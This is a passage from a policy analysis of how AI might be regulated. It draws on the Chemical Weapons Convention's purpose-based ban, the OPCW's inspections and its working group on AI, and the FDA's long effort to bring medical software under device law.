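The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, examined in 2024 how well the FDA's approach to medicines would transfer to AI. The FDA is powerful because a company cannot market a drug without its approval. AI has no such requirement. A statute could create one, as the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would by forbidding deployment without compliance, but a requirement that applies only at release would not cover a model that a company uses only internally. Anthropic's framework covers some internal use through the risk reports.

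It is also unclear which companies such a body should cover. The institute observes that if every company that builds AI for its own purposes counts, then Walmart is an AI company. Thresholds based on computing power avoid this problem, but the Biden administration's threshold of 10²⁶ operations excluded every system then in use. The institute also thinks the risks depend closely on where people use a system. That is a strong argument against using a threshold to govern bias in hiring, but a weaker argument against using one for biological weapons, where what the model can do matters more than the setting. Anthropic accepts that dangerous models may become cheaper to train, in which case its own threshold would start to miss them.

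The institute's third worry is that a new regulator with a loosely worded statute would be vulnerable in court, because *Chevron* deference has ended and the "major questions" doctrine requires an agency to have clear authority from Congress to decide matters of vast economic and political significance. It recommends that Congress explicitly give the regulator the power to settle ambiguities in its statute.

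A body that governs AI would also need funding. By one 2022 estimate, fees from applicant companies pay for 65 percent of the FDA's work, and the agency reports to those companies on how it spends the fees. Sustained public funding from Congress would avoid this dependence on industry. For private evaluators, Anthropic suggests a pooled industry fund, so that no developer pays its own evaluator.

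Libertarian critics object to the power itself. Out of Control's *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?* opposes licensing but considers the June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models off the market worse, because officials did not explain it publicly. It argues that all software has vulnerabilities, so a government looking for a reason to stop a release will always find one, and that companies unable to predict the rule will hold back useful products. It also suspects that Anthropic may gain from the precedent. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares the company to a drug maker that designs an approval process too expensive for makers of generics.

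The charge of self-interest is fair, though Anthropic's thresholds would exempt nearly all small companies. Large developers that publish their models for anyone to download would have more to fear, since they cannot restrict a model once others have copies. As for discretion, licensing has emerged even without a licensing statute. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes the administration's framework for advanced models as voluntary in name only, and the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had already reached much the same view of the June policy. *Out of Control* calls for Congress to replace this improvised system with clear standards and transparent procedures under civilian control, as does Amodei. The two still differ on whether a developer should have to pass a test before release.

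### Where the two camps part

Supporters of existing regulators and supporters of a new body disagree partly about values, such as how much risk to accept for faster progress. The rest of their disagreement is about five questions of how institutions behave, and older technologies provide evidence on each.

If a mandate can be defined by purpose, an old law may cover things its drafters never imagined, and the case for a new body weakens. The best test is whether governments have enforced the Chemical Weapons Convention's general purpose criterion against chemicals missing from the treaty's lists, or in practice control only the listed ones. A general-purpose model is a harder case, since its developer may not declare any particular use.

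Chilson and Thierer think weekly updates would defeat a mandatory audit. The FDA has also had to deal with changing products, in deciding how to review software that changes after approval. Its record would support relying on sectoral regulators if it solved this problem early, under its existing statute, and caught dangerous products. Long delays, or a need for Congress to intervene, would support purpose-built powers. Export licensing faces a similar test when customers use a model over the internet while it stays in its developer's data centre.

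MacCarthy would limit his regulator to companies that use AI in certain industries, and Amodei would limit his to the models. Both proposals confine the regulator to one layer, so they depend on a boundary that doesn't move. The FCC spent decades trying to regulate telephone lines while leaving the computers attached to them alone, so its record should show whether companies respected the boundary between the two and how often the agency had to redraw it.

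Corrigan and Daniels hope that when agencies stretch their authority, it will mostly survive a challenge. The evidence is in court records, which show how often judges accepted an agency's new reading of an old term, how many years the litigation took, and whether the reading lasted when the presidency changed hands.

Some cases fall between sectors, such as a person at home with a poison recipe, but one example does not show how common they are. The United States once told its existing agencies to share responsibility for regulating biotechnology, and Britain has tried the same with AI. If those regulators found few gaps and closed them quickly, a hub that only advises would probably be enough. If gaps stayed open for years while every agency knew about them, that would be a reason to give the hub powers of its own.

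## Can a ban on purposes cover what a list misses? The Chemical Weapons Convention

The negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention had to cover poisons that nobody had invented yet while still allowing dangerous chemicals with ordinary uses. Some of the gases that killed soldiers in the First World War, for example, are now raw materials for plastics. A list of banned substances would have missed the new poisons and outlawed the useful chemicals. The negotiators therefore banned toxic chemicals according to their purpose and used lists only to decide which plants report to inspectors. States have since had to apply the ban to several chemicals missing from the lists. The definition has held up well, much better than the system for enforcing it.

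### A ban with exceptions

Article II of the Convention defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes, whatever its origin. Every such chemical counts as a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose, and this exemption applies only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". The same rule covers precursors, the chemicals that react to form toxic ones. Commentators call this rule the "general purpose criterion", a term that does not appear in the treaty.

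The permitted purposes are peaceful activities such as industry, farming, research and medicine; protection against chemical weapons; military uses that do not depend on toxicity; and law enforcement, including domestic riot control.

The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids a toxic chemical unless its holder has a permitted purpose for it, whereas most criminal laws forbid only what they describe. The treaty therefore covers a new poison as soon as a chemist invents it.

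The words about types and quantities make this workable because inspectors can check which chemicals a holder has and how much, even though they cannot observe intentions. A laboratory could believably claim a protective purpose for a gram of nerve agent kept to test gas masks, but not for several tonnes. The type of chemical can also show that a claimed purpose is false. The treaty defines a riot control agent as one whose effects disappear shortly after exposure ends, so a police force could not justify a stock of something that blisters the skin for weeks.

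Article II applies a narrower test to objects than to chemicals. A munition or device is a chemical weapon only if it was "specifically designed" to cause harm by releasing toxic chemicals, and other equipment counts only if it was designed for direct use with such munitions. An ordinary helicopter is therefore not a chemical weapon, even when its crew uses it to drop chemical munitions.

### What the schedules decide

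The treaty's Annex on Chemicals contains three lists, called schedules, of chemicals that governments must declare and that inspectors check. The introduction to the schedules, in the OPCW's text of the treaty, states that they "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons".

Schedule 1 covers chemicals that have been used as weapons or are at high risk of such use, and that have little or no other use, such as sarin, mustard gas and ricin. A member state may hold no more than one tonne of these chemicals in total, and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. Schedule 2 covers chemicals that pose a significant risk and that industry does not make in large commercial quantities. Schedule 3 covers those that industry may make in large quantities, including phosgene and hydrogen cyanide. Many entries describe a family of related molecules, so the lists cover some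 chemicals that nobody has made.

The treaty also covers large plants that make unlisted organic chemicals, roughly any identifiable carbon compound outside the schedules. A government could in principle redirect these plants' equipment and staff to weapons.

Suppose a civilian plant makes 500 tonnes a year of a single product. Its duties depend almost entirely on what the product is.

| Product, 500 tonnes a year | Declared to the OPCW? | Open to routine inspection? | Banned as a weapon? |
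| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phosgene (Schedule 3) | Yes, because it exceeds 30 tonnes | Yes, because it exceeds 200 tonnes | Yes |
| An unlisted organic chemical | Yes, because it exceeds 200 tonnes | Yes, because it exceeds 200 tonnes | Yes, if toxic |
| Chlorine (unlisted, not organic) | No | No | Yes |

For the phosgene plant, the government must report the site's name, location and main activities within 90 days after the end of each year, along with the chemical, the purposes of production and the approximate quantity, given as a range (here 200 to 1,000 tonnes). It must also report the plant's expected production at least 60 days before each year begins. Inspectors can arrive on 120 hours' notice and normally stay for no more than 24 hours. They compare the plant with its declaration and look mainly for signs of a Schedule 1 chemical.

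If the same plant made 100 tonnes, the government would declare it but inspectors would not routinely visit. If it made 20 tonnes, the government would not have to declare it. The UK government's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025), a guide for companies, gives the example of a site below the 30-tonne threshold that does not have to submit a return. India's national authority, the NACWC, tells companies that inspection thresholds are generally ten times the declaration thresholds. That is true for Schedule 2, but for Schedule 3 the ratio is closer to seven.

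Governments have to report much less about unlisted organic chemicals. They declare each site's location, main activities, approximate number of plants and production band, but need not name the product. For compounds containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine, the declaration threshold falls to 30 tonnes per plant, though inspections still begin above 200 tonnes. Sites that make only explosives or hydrocarbons need not be declared.

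A chlorine plant does not have to report to the OPCW, however much it produces. Water companies and plastics makers use chlorine in enormous quantities, so reports on all of it would have been of little use to inspectors. The ban on using chlorine as a weapon still applies to everyone who buys it.

### How many plants the inspectors reach

Several thousand plants worldwide are open to inspection, and most of them make unlisted organic chemicals. The UK government's *Statement to the 30th Session of the Conference of States Parties* welcomes a "return to 241" industry inspections in 2027, which implies that recent years have had fewer. Even at 241 a year, inspectors would visit the average site less than once a decade, although they visit the riskiest plants more often.

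A formula limits the inspection burden on countries with large chemical industries. For Schedule 3 and unlisted organic sites combined, a country receives at most three inspections a year plus 5 percent of its number of declared sites, and never more than 20. A country with 100 such sites can therefore receive up to eight. The limit of 20 is reached at 340 sites, and at that rate, inspecting every site once in a country with 1,000 would take 50 years. Inspectors choose sites at random, with some weighting for geography and risk, so no plant can be sure that it will not be inspected.

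That is enough to discourage a company or a ministry from diverting a large plant. It would be a poor way to search for hidden weapons, but that is not its purpose. The UK government (2016) describes inspections as a confidence-building measure that should also deter, and says their basic job is to check that declarations are accurate.

Even the accuracy of declarations is difficult to check. About 90 states submit them, and nearly a third of those states use non-standard formats, some printed and some handwritten, according to the OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by a working group of its scientific advisers. The declarations arrive in six languages and run from half a page to more than 2,000 pages. Staff enter the non-standard ones by hand. The OPCW therefore lacks the structured data needed to spot odd patterns across countries and years.

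Trade figures have a similar problem, because exporting and importing governments often report different quantities of the same chemical. According to a WTO guide, the Convention's members did not agree on what "import" meant for declarations until 2008, eleven years after the Convention came into force.

Any member of the Convention can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory, declared or not, to settle suspicions that routine inspection cannot. Only a three-quarters vote of the OPCW's Executive Council can stop it. Of the Convention's tools, this one best suits the general purpose criterion because it does not depend on the schedules, but no government had used it by 2025. A request is a public accusation, and governments seem to prefer raising their doubts privately.

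### Chlorine in Syria

Syria joined the Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, and the OPCW verified the destruction of its declared stockpile by the following year. Koblentz (2026) recounts in *Chemical Security Is National Security* that President Bashar al-Assad continued to use chemical weapons. Much of what his forces used was chlorine, dropped from helicopters in barrels and cylinders.

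Chlorine has never been on the Convention's schedules of listed chemicals. Syria could legally buy it for water treatment without declaring it, and the destruction of Syria's declared stockpile did not include it. But dropping a cylinder of chlorine from a helicopter onto a town had no plausible peaceful purpose. OPCW investigators found in 2014 that attackers had used chlorine as a weapon, and the UN Security Council condemned its use in March 2015, both without any change to the treaty. Syria's defence was to deny the attacks, which suggests that the treaty's definition of a chemical weapon was hard to dispute.

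Enforcing the ban was harder. The OPCW's fact-finding team could establish whether an attack had involved chemicals but had no power to say who was responsible. A joint UN and OPCW team identified perpetrators until 2017, when Russia vetoed its renewal. The following year the Convention's members voted to let OPCW staff identify perpetrators themselves, but only in Syria. In 2021 the members suspended Syria's voting rights.

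The investigators are still working through the cases. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) describes their fifth report, published that January. In it they found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped at least one pressurised cylinder on Kafr Zeita in October 2016, injuring 35 people. By then more than nine years had passed, and rebels had overthrown Assad.

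The same statement describes a visit to a military base near Aleppo in January 2026. The inspectors wanted to examine 75 undeclared cylinders that might count as chemical weapons, but Syrian officials at the base told them that the cylinders were gone and that they did not know where. The next day the Syrian authorities said that the cylinders had left the base on December 24 and had reportedly ended up as scrap at a local scrapyard. Only its purpose makes an ordinary gas cylinder a weapon, so most of the evidence was lost with the cylinders. The OPCW had resolved seven of the 26 questions about Syria's declarations since 2014. Koblentz reported in October that the United States had halted its funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons.

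### Novichok and the next unlisted poison

In March 2018 someone poisoned the former Russian intelligence officer Sergei Skripal and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury, using one of the Novichok nerve agents developed in the Soviet Union. Britain blamed Russia, which denied it. None of the Novichok agents was on Schedule 1 at the time. The attack was still illegal, because putting nerve agent on a door handle has no peaceful purpose, but a government could have held small amounts of a Novichok agent without telling the OPCW.

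The schedules have a faster route for changes than the rest of the treaty. An amendment to the treaty needs a majority of all members in favor and none against. For a change to a schedule, the Director-General has 60 days to assess a proposal and the Executive Council has 90 more to make a recommendation. If it recommends adoption and no member objects within a further 90 days, the change passes, and it takes effect 180 days after the members receive notice. An unopposed change that used every day allowed would take about fourteen months. An objection sends the question to the Conference of the States Parties, the annual meeting of all members.

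In October 2018, Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed adding two families of Novichok agents to Schedule 1, and Russia followed with its own proposal. The Conference adopted versions of both by consensus in November 2019. Schedule 1 gained four entries, three for Novichok agents and one for a different class of nerve agents that Russia had put forward. The entries took effect in June 2020, twenty months after the first proposal. The members had never added chemicals to the schedules before.

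The new entries proved incomplete by the end of the summer. In August 2020 the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill on a flight from Siberia. At Germany's request, the OPCW analysed his blood and urine and found a nerve agent. The agent was similar in structure to the newly listed ones but was not on the list, though nobody argued that this made the poisoning lawful.

Navalny died in a Russian prison in February 2024. Two years later, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom announced that samples from his remains contained epibatidine, a toxin first found in a South American frog. Chemists once studied it as a painkiller but gave up because the gap between a useful dose and a dangerous one was too small. It is not on any of the convention's schedules, although the Director-General described it as more toxic than VX, a Schedule 1 nerve agent.

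The five governments wrote to the Director-General, who replied about two weeks later, on March 2, that any toxic chemical used to kill or harm people through its toxicity counts as a chemical weapon under Article II, whether it came from a frog or a laboratory. He told the OPCW's Executive Council that the Biological Weapons Convention might also apply, but that the Chemical Weapons Convention still covered the case. He was applying the general purpose criterion as its drafters intended.

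The Director-General then said it was up to the member states and the Council to deal with the matter. His staff cannot open an investigation on their own initiative. He had just explained this about Sudan, where he called reports of chemical attacks a serious concern but had received no sufficiently substantiated request to do more. In Ukraine, OPCW teams went at the government's invitation and confirmed that battlefield samples contained CS, a tear gas. The treaty allows police to use CS for crowd control but bans it as a method of warfare, so identifying the chemical is not enough to show a violation without knowing the circumstances of its use.

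### The trouble with permitted purposes

When a rule forbids everything except a few purposes, its strength depends on how broadly governments read the exceptions. The exception for law enforcement proved the most troublesome. In October 2002 Chechen gunmen took more than 800 people hostage in a Moscow theatre. Russian forces pumped an aerosol of drugs related to fentanyl into the building before they stormed it, and the drugs killed more than 120 hostages.

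The operation looked like law enforcement, which the treaty permits. But the drugs act on the central nervous system, the dose that sedates is close to the dose that kills, and nobody can control how much each person in a crowd breathes in. Other governments worried that a state could develop a new kind of chemical weapon and call it police equipment. Adding the drugs to a schedule would have been an awkward remedy, because hospitals need fentanyl and the concern was about one use of it.

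So in December 2021 the Conference interpreted the law enforcement exception instead of changing the schedules. It decided that using aerosols of such chemicals is inconsistent with law enforcement as a permitted purpose. The vote was 85 to 10, with 33 abstentions, and Russia voted against.

The Convention's members updated a purpose-based rule without an amendment, before most countries owned such weapons. But the decision came nineteen years after the Moscow siege, and fewer than half of the 193 members voted for it. A government that voted against it can argue that a majority cannot change what the treaty means for those who disagree. The decision also covers only aerosols and does not require members to declare anything.

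### National law and export controls

The OPCW deals with governments, so national law governs what companies and private individuals do. According to the OPCW's page on chemical terrorism, *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons*, Article VII requires each member to make it a crime for people to do anything the treaty forbids states to do. Each member must also set up a national authority, which collects declarations from companies and escorts inspectors.

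How well the ban covers unlisted chemicals within a country depends on how the legislature wrote it into national law. If the criminal code refers only to the treaty's schedules, a prosecutor cannot bring a chemical weapons charge for an attack with chlorine, which is not on them. Britain's Chemical Weapons Act 1996 follows the treaty's wording on purposes, types and quantities, and its maximum penalty is life imprisonment.

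The American law also copied the broad definition, and in *Bond v. United States* (2014) the Supreme Court declined to apply it as written. Carol Anne Bond had spread irritant chemicals on surfaces that her husband's lover was likely to touch, and the woman suffered a minor thumb burn. Federal prosecutors charged Bond with using a chemical weapon. Read literally, the statute covered her, because the chemicals were toxic and she had no peaceful purpose. The Court held that Congress had not clearly meant to turn a local assault into a chemical weapons crime, and threw out the conviction. A purpose-based definition can cover so much that judges start to narrow it. Crootof and Ard describe the same problem of breadth when a rule about guns in a park becomes a rule about anything harmful.

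Exporting countries also have their own controls on trade. After UN investigators confirmed in 1984 that Iraq was using chemical weapons against Iran, it became clear that Iraq had obtained many of the materials through ordinary commerce. Australia invited other exporting countries to coordinate their licensing, and the resulting Australia Group first met in 1985. It now has 43 members, including the European Union, and is not based on a treaty. The members agree by consensus on common lists of chemicals, equipment and biological agents, and each enforces them through its own export law.

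The group's lists go beyond the Convention's schedules and include factory equipment as well as chemicals. Since 2002 its guidelines have also called for a "catch-all" rule, which requires exporters to apply for a licence for an unlisted item if they know, or the government has warned them, that the buyer intends it for chemical or biological weapons. The United States, a founding member, has catch-all powers in its own export law. Like Article II, the rule depends on purpose, which raises the same difficulty of proving what somebody knew or intended. Without a government warning, the rule would not apply to an honest exporter fooled by a front company.

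Some developing countries have long objected that a group of exporters decides who may buy ordinary industrial goods, although the Convention promises its members free trade in chemistry for peaceful purposes. The group's defenders answer that licences are rarely refused. Both can be right, since importers may resent needing permission even if they usually get it.

### The 2022 drug-discovery experiment

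Artificial intelligence became a serious part of the debate on chemical weapons in 2022, when Fabio Urbina and colleagues published *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery*. For a conference on arms control, they took a commercial model that proposed new medicines and normally avoided toxic molecules, and changed its settings to favour toxicity. It generated tens of thousands of molecules with very high predicted toxicity, some of them related to known warfare agents.

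The experiment showed that a tool for finding medicines could search for poisons with very little adjustment, and that nobody had been watching for this. But the toxicity was only predicted. The researchers did not make or test any of the molecules, so they did not establish how many were really poisonous, how many a chemist could make, or whether any would last long enough in storage or in the air to work as a weapon. They also did not show that a novice could do the same, since they were specialists with their own software and data.

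The tools for making chemicals have changed since then. The OPCW's working group describes software that plans the steps for making a molecule, commercial laboratories that run experiments on instructions sent over the internet, and AI agents that coordinate several stages of the work at once. Some of the planning services do little or nothing to check who is using them. The group notes that chemical weapons have historically required practical know-how as well as materials and equipment, and it expects AI to reduce the need for some of that know-how. It also reports that automated laboratories are still mainly in advanced research settings, and cites a review that found that their security risks appear manageable with precautions.

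### The treaty body's working group on AI

The Director-General set up the working group in December 2024 to identify how AI could support or undermine the Convention. Its fifteen members came from fourteen countries and were drawn from the OPCW's scientific advisers, universities, and the technology and chemical industries. Its mandate ran through 2025. The group heard 26 presentations and published its report in March 2026. At that point the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board had not yet formally adopted it.

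Eight of the report's sixteen recommendations are about how the OPCW itself should use AI. The first priority is software to read declarations, modelled on a system at the International Atomic Energy Agency, with a person checking every record. Others include simulated inspections for training, a secure chatbot for staff, and better tools for identifying chemicals from sensor readings. The group also wants the OPCW to use AI to map toxic chemicals similar to known warfare agents, so that it can recognise an unfamiliar one sooner. It advises hiring data scientists and software engineers, which suggests that the OPCW, an organisation of chemists, has too few of them.

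The recommendations about misuse are much weaker. The group says the OPCW should keep a list of companies that sell AI tools for planning chemical synthesis, and "attempt to raise awareness" of the Convention among them. It also says the OPCW should build partnerships with AI developers and scientific journals, and draw up warning signs of misuse for national authorities to look for. The group discusses stronger safeguards, such as checking users' identities, screening requests and testing models for dangerous abilities before release. These safeguards come mostly from research on biological tools, and the OPCW can only encourage companies to adopt them.

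According to the report, the OPCW has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI, although the group thinks it could contribute to certification standards. The report also acknowledges that many of the important advances in AI happen outside chemistry, where the OPCW has little expertise. Its inspectors can enter a declared phosgene plant because the plant's government agreed to this by treaty, but no government has agreed to let them into an AI company.

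### Does AI make the Convention obsolete?

The schedules have 47 entries, so a treaty of this kind can seem outdated if software can propose thousands of new poisons in a few hours. The working group says that known warfare agents have thousands of possible chemical relatives that may be just as lethal and that fall outside current controls.

As a claim about the ban, this is wrong. All of those chemicals are toxic chemicals under Article II, and anyone who made one as a weapon would break the same rule as someone who made sarin. The epibatidine letter tested this directly, and the Director-General did not need to know whether the molecule came from a frog, a chemist or a computer. The reply that the ban already covers new agents, and that only verification lags, is therefore correct but incomplete.

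How much reassurance the ban offers depends on who is making the weapon. An army that wants a stockpile needs tonnes of the agent, which takes a plant, workers and supplies. Designing the molecule by computer would remove one of the easier obstacles. The plant might still be among the declared makers of organic chemicals, which inspectors could visit. But under the treaty's sampling rules, inspectors look for undeclared scheduled chemicals, so they would find a wholly new agent harder to recognise. Better detection and more inspections would help, and the working group's proposals on detection are sensible.

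Declarations have never protected much against an assassin or a small group, because they are required only for quantities far larger than a murder takes. In 1995 the religious sect Aum Shinrikyo killed thirteen people on the Tokyo subway with sarin it had made itself, without AI. Police, chemical suppliers and export officers are responsible for guarding against such attacks. AI may increase the number of people who could attempt one, but the company running the model might also notice the attempt. The Convention does not require that company to look for such attempts.

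Article II does not extend easily to the model either. Software is neither a toxic chemical nor a precursor, and a general-purpose model would fail the "specifically designed" test for equipment, just as the helicopter does. The treaty also forbids anyone "to assist, encourage or induce" a prohibited activity, which would presumably cover a developer who knowingly helped a poisoner, but it sets no standard for a developer who was only careless. The members could add one through national law, or conceivably through a Conference decision like the one in 2021, but an amendment would fail if a single member voted against it.

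A legislature could use the drafters' method and forbid any use of AI to make chemical weapons, whatever the model. It would have more trouble adapting the clause on types and quantities, which made the method enforceable. An inspector who finds several tonnes of nerve agent in a laboratory can reject the explanation that it is for testing gas masks. A language model has no comparable quantity to inspect, and a student doing chemistry homework and a poisoner could put their questions to the same copy.

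## Can device law take in software? How the FDA did it

Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention have to infer a holder's purpose from what is in the laboratory. American device law also depends on purpose, but a company has to tell customers what its product is for to sell it, so the FDA can usually read the purpose off the label. Partly for this reason, the statute Congress wrote for physical devices in 1976 could also cover software. Adapting the FDA's tools to software took much longer, and Congress had to help twice.

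### What makes something a device

The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act defines a device as an instrument, machine, implant, "contrivance" or similar article that its maker intends for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, or for affecting the body's structure or functions. An article that works mainly by chemical action is a drug instead. The consultancy Hardian Health calls the definition broad and treats it as covering any software with a medical purpose (*The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*, 2026).

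The FDA judges a product's intended use by the maker's labels, advertising and other conduct. One of its examples is a phone app that switches on a light. Device law covers the app if the company sells it to doctors for examining patients, but not if the company sells it as a torch. If a doctor examines a throat with the ordinary torch app, its maker does not become a device company.

### Three classes and three routes

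All device makers must follow the FDA's general controls, which include reporting serious injuries. Their other duties depend on the device's risk. Class I covers low-risk products such as tongue depressors, few of which the FDA reviews before sale. Class II covers moderate-risk products such as CT scanners. Class III covers devices that sustain life or could pose an unreasonable risk of injury, such as pacemakers.

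A class III device normally needs premarket approval, for which the maker must give reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective. This generally takes at least one prospective trial, according to Vokinger, Hwang and Kesselheim (2022), in *Lifecycle Regulation and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Medical Devices*. Most class II devices that need review get 510(k) clearance, named after a section of the Act. The maker must show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a device already legally on the market, called the predicate. The two must have the same intended use, and differences in technology must not raise new kinds of safety question.

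A new device with no suitable predicate falls into class III automatically, however harmless it is. Congress created the De Novo route in 1997 to deal with this. The maker asks the FDA to put the device in class I or II, and if the FDA agrees, later products can use it as their predicate.

Software entered the system largely through predicates. In 2018 the FDA cleared Arterys Oncology DL, a machine-learning program that helps diagnose liver and lung cancer. Vokinger and colleagues trace its predicates back to heart-imaging software from 1998, and from there to devices sold before 1976. Each comparison in the chain may be reasonable, but the last product can work very differently from the first. *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI* (Kim, 2026) argues that substantial equivalence is fundamentally incompatible with machine learning, partly for this reason.

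### The Therac-25

The FDA learned how dangerous software could be from a radiation therapy machine. The Therac-25, made by the state-owned Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), treated tumours with either electrons or X-rays, and a turntable moved the right equipment into the beam for each. On the older Therac-20, mechanical interlocks and separate circuits prevented the beam from firing when the turntable was in an unsafe position. AECL left many of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead.

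The FDA cleared the machine through the 510(k) route in March 1983. The agency's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database lists it under "Couch, Radiation Therapy, Powered". AECL's safety analysis that month left out programming errors, on the grounds that testing had reduced them and that software does not wear out.

Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave massive overdoses to six patients in the United States and Canada, some of whom died. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the accidents from lawsuits and government files. The first patient, at a clinic in Marietta, Georgia, told the technician that the machine had burned her, and he replied that this was not possible. The clinic's physicist later estimated that she had received 15,000 to 20,000 rads, when a normal dose is about 200. After the second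 overdose, the manufacturer, AECL, blamed a switch, though it could not reproduce the fault. It redesigned the switch mechanism and claimed that the machine was now safer by at least five orders of magnitude, but four more patients were overdosed after that.

Two of those overdoses, in Tyler, Texas, depended on an operator editing the prescription at a particular moment. Staff in factories and hospitals had run the machines for thousands of hours without triggering the fault. The Therac-20 contained the same software error, but its interlocks prevented any injury. Leveson and Turner conclude that safety is "a quality of the system in which the software is used", not of the software itself. This is a good argument for leaving software to regulators who understand the machine or the clinic around it.

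The FDA had authority over the software because it was part of a machine the agency already regulated, but its tools for learning about accidents were weaker. Manufacturers had to report injuries but hospitals did not, and the FDA apparently learned of the Marietta accident only after the Tyler accidents in 1986. Congress extended the reporting requirement to hospitals in 1990.

The agency also had little expertise in software. In February 1987 the director of its radiological products division wrote that it was "impossible" for the device centre to find every way the software could fail. The FDA therefore required a hardware interlock on the turntable, which would work whatever the software did, and asked AECL to advise hospitals to stop routine treatment until the company had fixed the machine. Leveson and Turner call the agency's response impressive given its limited experience. But a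 hardware interlock needs a physical part to lock, so it can't be used on a program that only gives a doctor advice.

### Brannigan's bedpan

Standalone software raised a question about the scope of device law. In 1986 Vincent Brannigan, a professor at the University of Maryland, told a House subcommittee that FDA staff seemed to think software was "some kind of new bedpan". He said they were struggling to fit something very strange in with the other products they regulated, and had chosen to treat it the same way because that was easier than creating a separate programme.

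The FDA published a draft policy on computer products in 1987 and revised it in 1989, claiming authority over software inside devices and some standalone medical programs. According to Kim, the agency relied on the functional relationship between software and hardware, and on the word "contrivance" in the statute. Brannigan agreed that software inside a device was part of the device, but argued that a program which only evaluates patients from stored data, without examining or treating them, was outside the definition of a device. He described software as "somewhere between an idea and the expression of an idea". Kim agrees with him and compares the FDA's decision to classifying methods of peeling potatoes as kitchen appliances.

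This objection is stronger against the FDA's tools than against the scope of device law. Its manufacturing rules cover packaging, storage and servicing, which barely apply to a program. But the legal definition of a device depends mainly on what an article is for, and a program that looks for bleeding on a brain scan has as medical a purpose as the scanner. The definition's wording was still awkward for software. In 2013 an international working group chaired by the FDA wrote a definition that closely followed the American one but added "software" and dropped "contrivance". Kim sees this as a sign that the group found the American wording inadequate.

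The FDA claimed broad authority over software but used little of it. In the drafts, it planned not to actively regulate programs whose output a competent person could check before it affected a patient. MobiHealthNews' *How to Get FDA to Clear a Mobile Health App* describes the resulting category of software that is legally a device but needs no premarket submission.

The FDA never finished the policy. In the 1990s it was still deciding whether standalone software was a device, according to an undated trade report, *FDA weighs policing electronic patient record*. The agency explained in its *Policy for Device Software Functions and Mobile Medical Applications* (2019) that medical software "grew exponentially" after 1989 and became more varied and complex. In 2005 it formally withdrew the draft, which Cortez criticised for staying in place through a computer revolution.

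The FDA studied software-related recalls from 1983 to 1991 and found that more than 90 percent of the failures came from design errors, generally because companies had not validated the software before production. According to Mintz's *Coverage of FDA's AI/ML Medical Devices Workshop* (2021), this evidence supported a 1997 rule setting quality requirements for the design of devices, including their software. In 2002 the agency published *General Principles of Software Validation*, which advised companies on how to check that a program does what its users need. These measures told companies what to do if their program was a device, but did not settle which programs were devices.

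### Phones and the unenforced middle

Once anyone could publish a medical app for smartphones, the FDA had to reconsider which software to regulate. Its policy, drafted in 2011 and finalized in 2013, sorted apps into three groups. An app that turns a phone into a heart monitor is a device, and the FDA enforces the usual rules. A medical dictionary is not a device. The third group is low-risk apps that might meet the definition of a device, such as some that help patients manage a disease without giving specific treatment advice. The FDA uses "enforcement discretion" for these, meaning that it does not intend to apply device requirements.

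The FDA regulated the medical use of software and left the general-purpose platform alone. It did not treat phone makers or app stores as device manufacturers just because medical apps ran on their products. Supporters of sectoral regulation want the same arrangement for AI.

Enforcement discretion let the FDA narrow what it regulated in practice without new legislation, so the agency was mainly adapting an existing tool. But companies could rely only on a statement of intent, which the FDA could withdraw.

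### What Congress took out

In December 2016 Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act, which removed five kinds of software function from the definition of a device. Four are administration, encouraging a healthy lifestyle unrelated to disease, keeping electronic patient records, and transferring, storing or displaying certain data. The fifth is clinical decision support, which helps clinicians make decisions about a patient and is excluded only if it meets four criteria.

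1. It does not analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's diagnosis or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that the professional does not mainly rely on it.

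The Act also weakened Brannigan's argument about scope. By excluding particular software functions from the definition of a device, Congress implied that other medical software could be a device. The fourth criterion put into law the 1980s drafts' idea that software is safer when a competent person can check it.

Software for patients does not qualify for the fifth exclusion, because it does not advise a professional. An image-reading program fails the first criterion, however clearly its results are explained.

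### The guidance in 2026

In 2022, the FDA published a strict interpretation of the criteria, under which software counted as a device if it gave a single answer instead of a list of options, or if it calculated a patient's risk of a specific disease. Critics, including the senator who now chairs the Senate health committee, said the agency had added conditions without a clear basis in the statute, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

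The FDA relaxed its position in January 2026 and issued the current text on January 29. Under *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a program that gives a specific diagnosis or treatment instruction still fails the third criterion. But the FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other criteria.

The agency's examples show how fine the distinctions are. It will not enforce the rules against a program that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. But it will regulate a program that predicts trouble in the next 24 hours, because a doctor in a hurry has little time to question the answer. A program may turn a radiologist's written findings into a summary with a recommended diagnosis, but it needs FDA review if it analyses the image itself.

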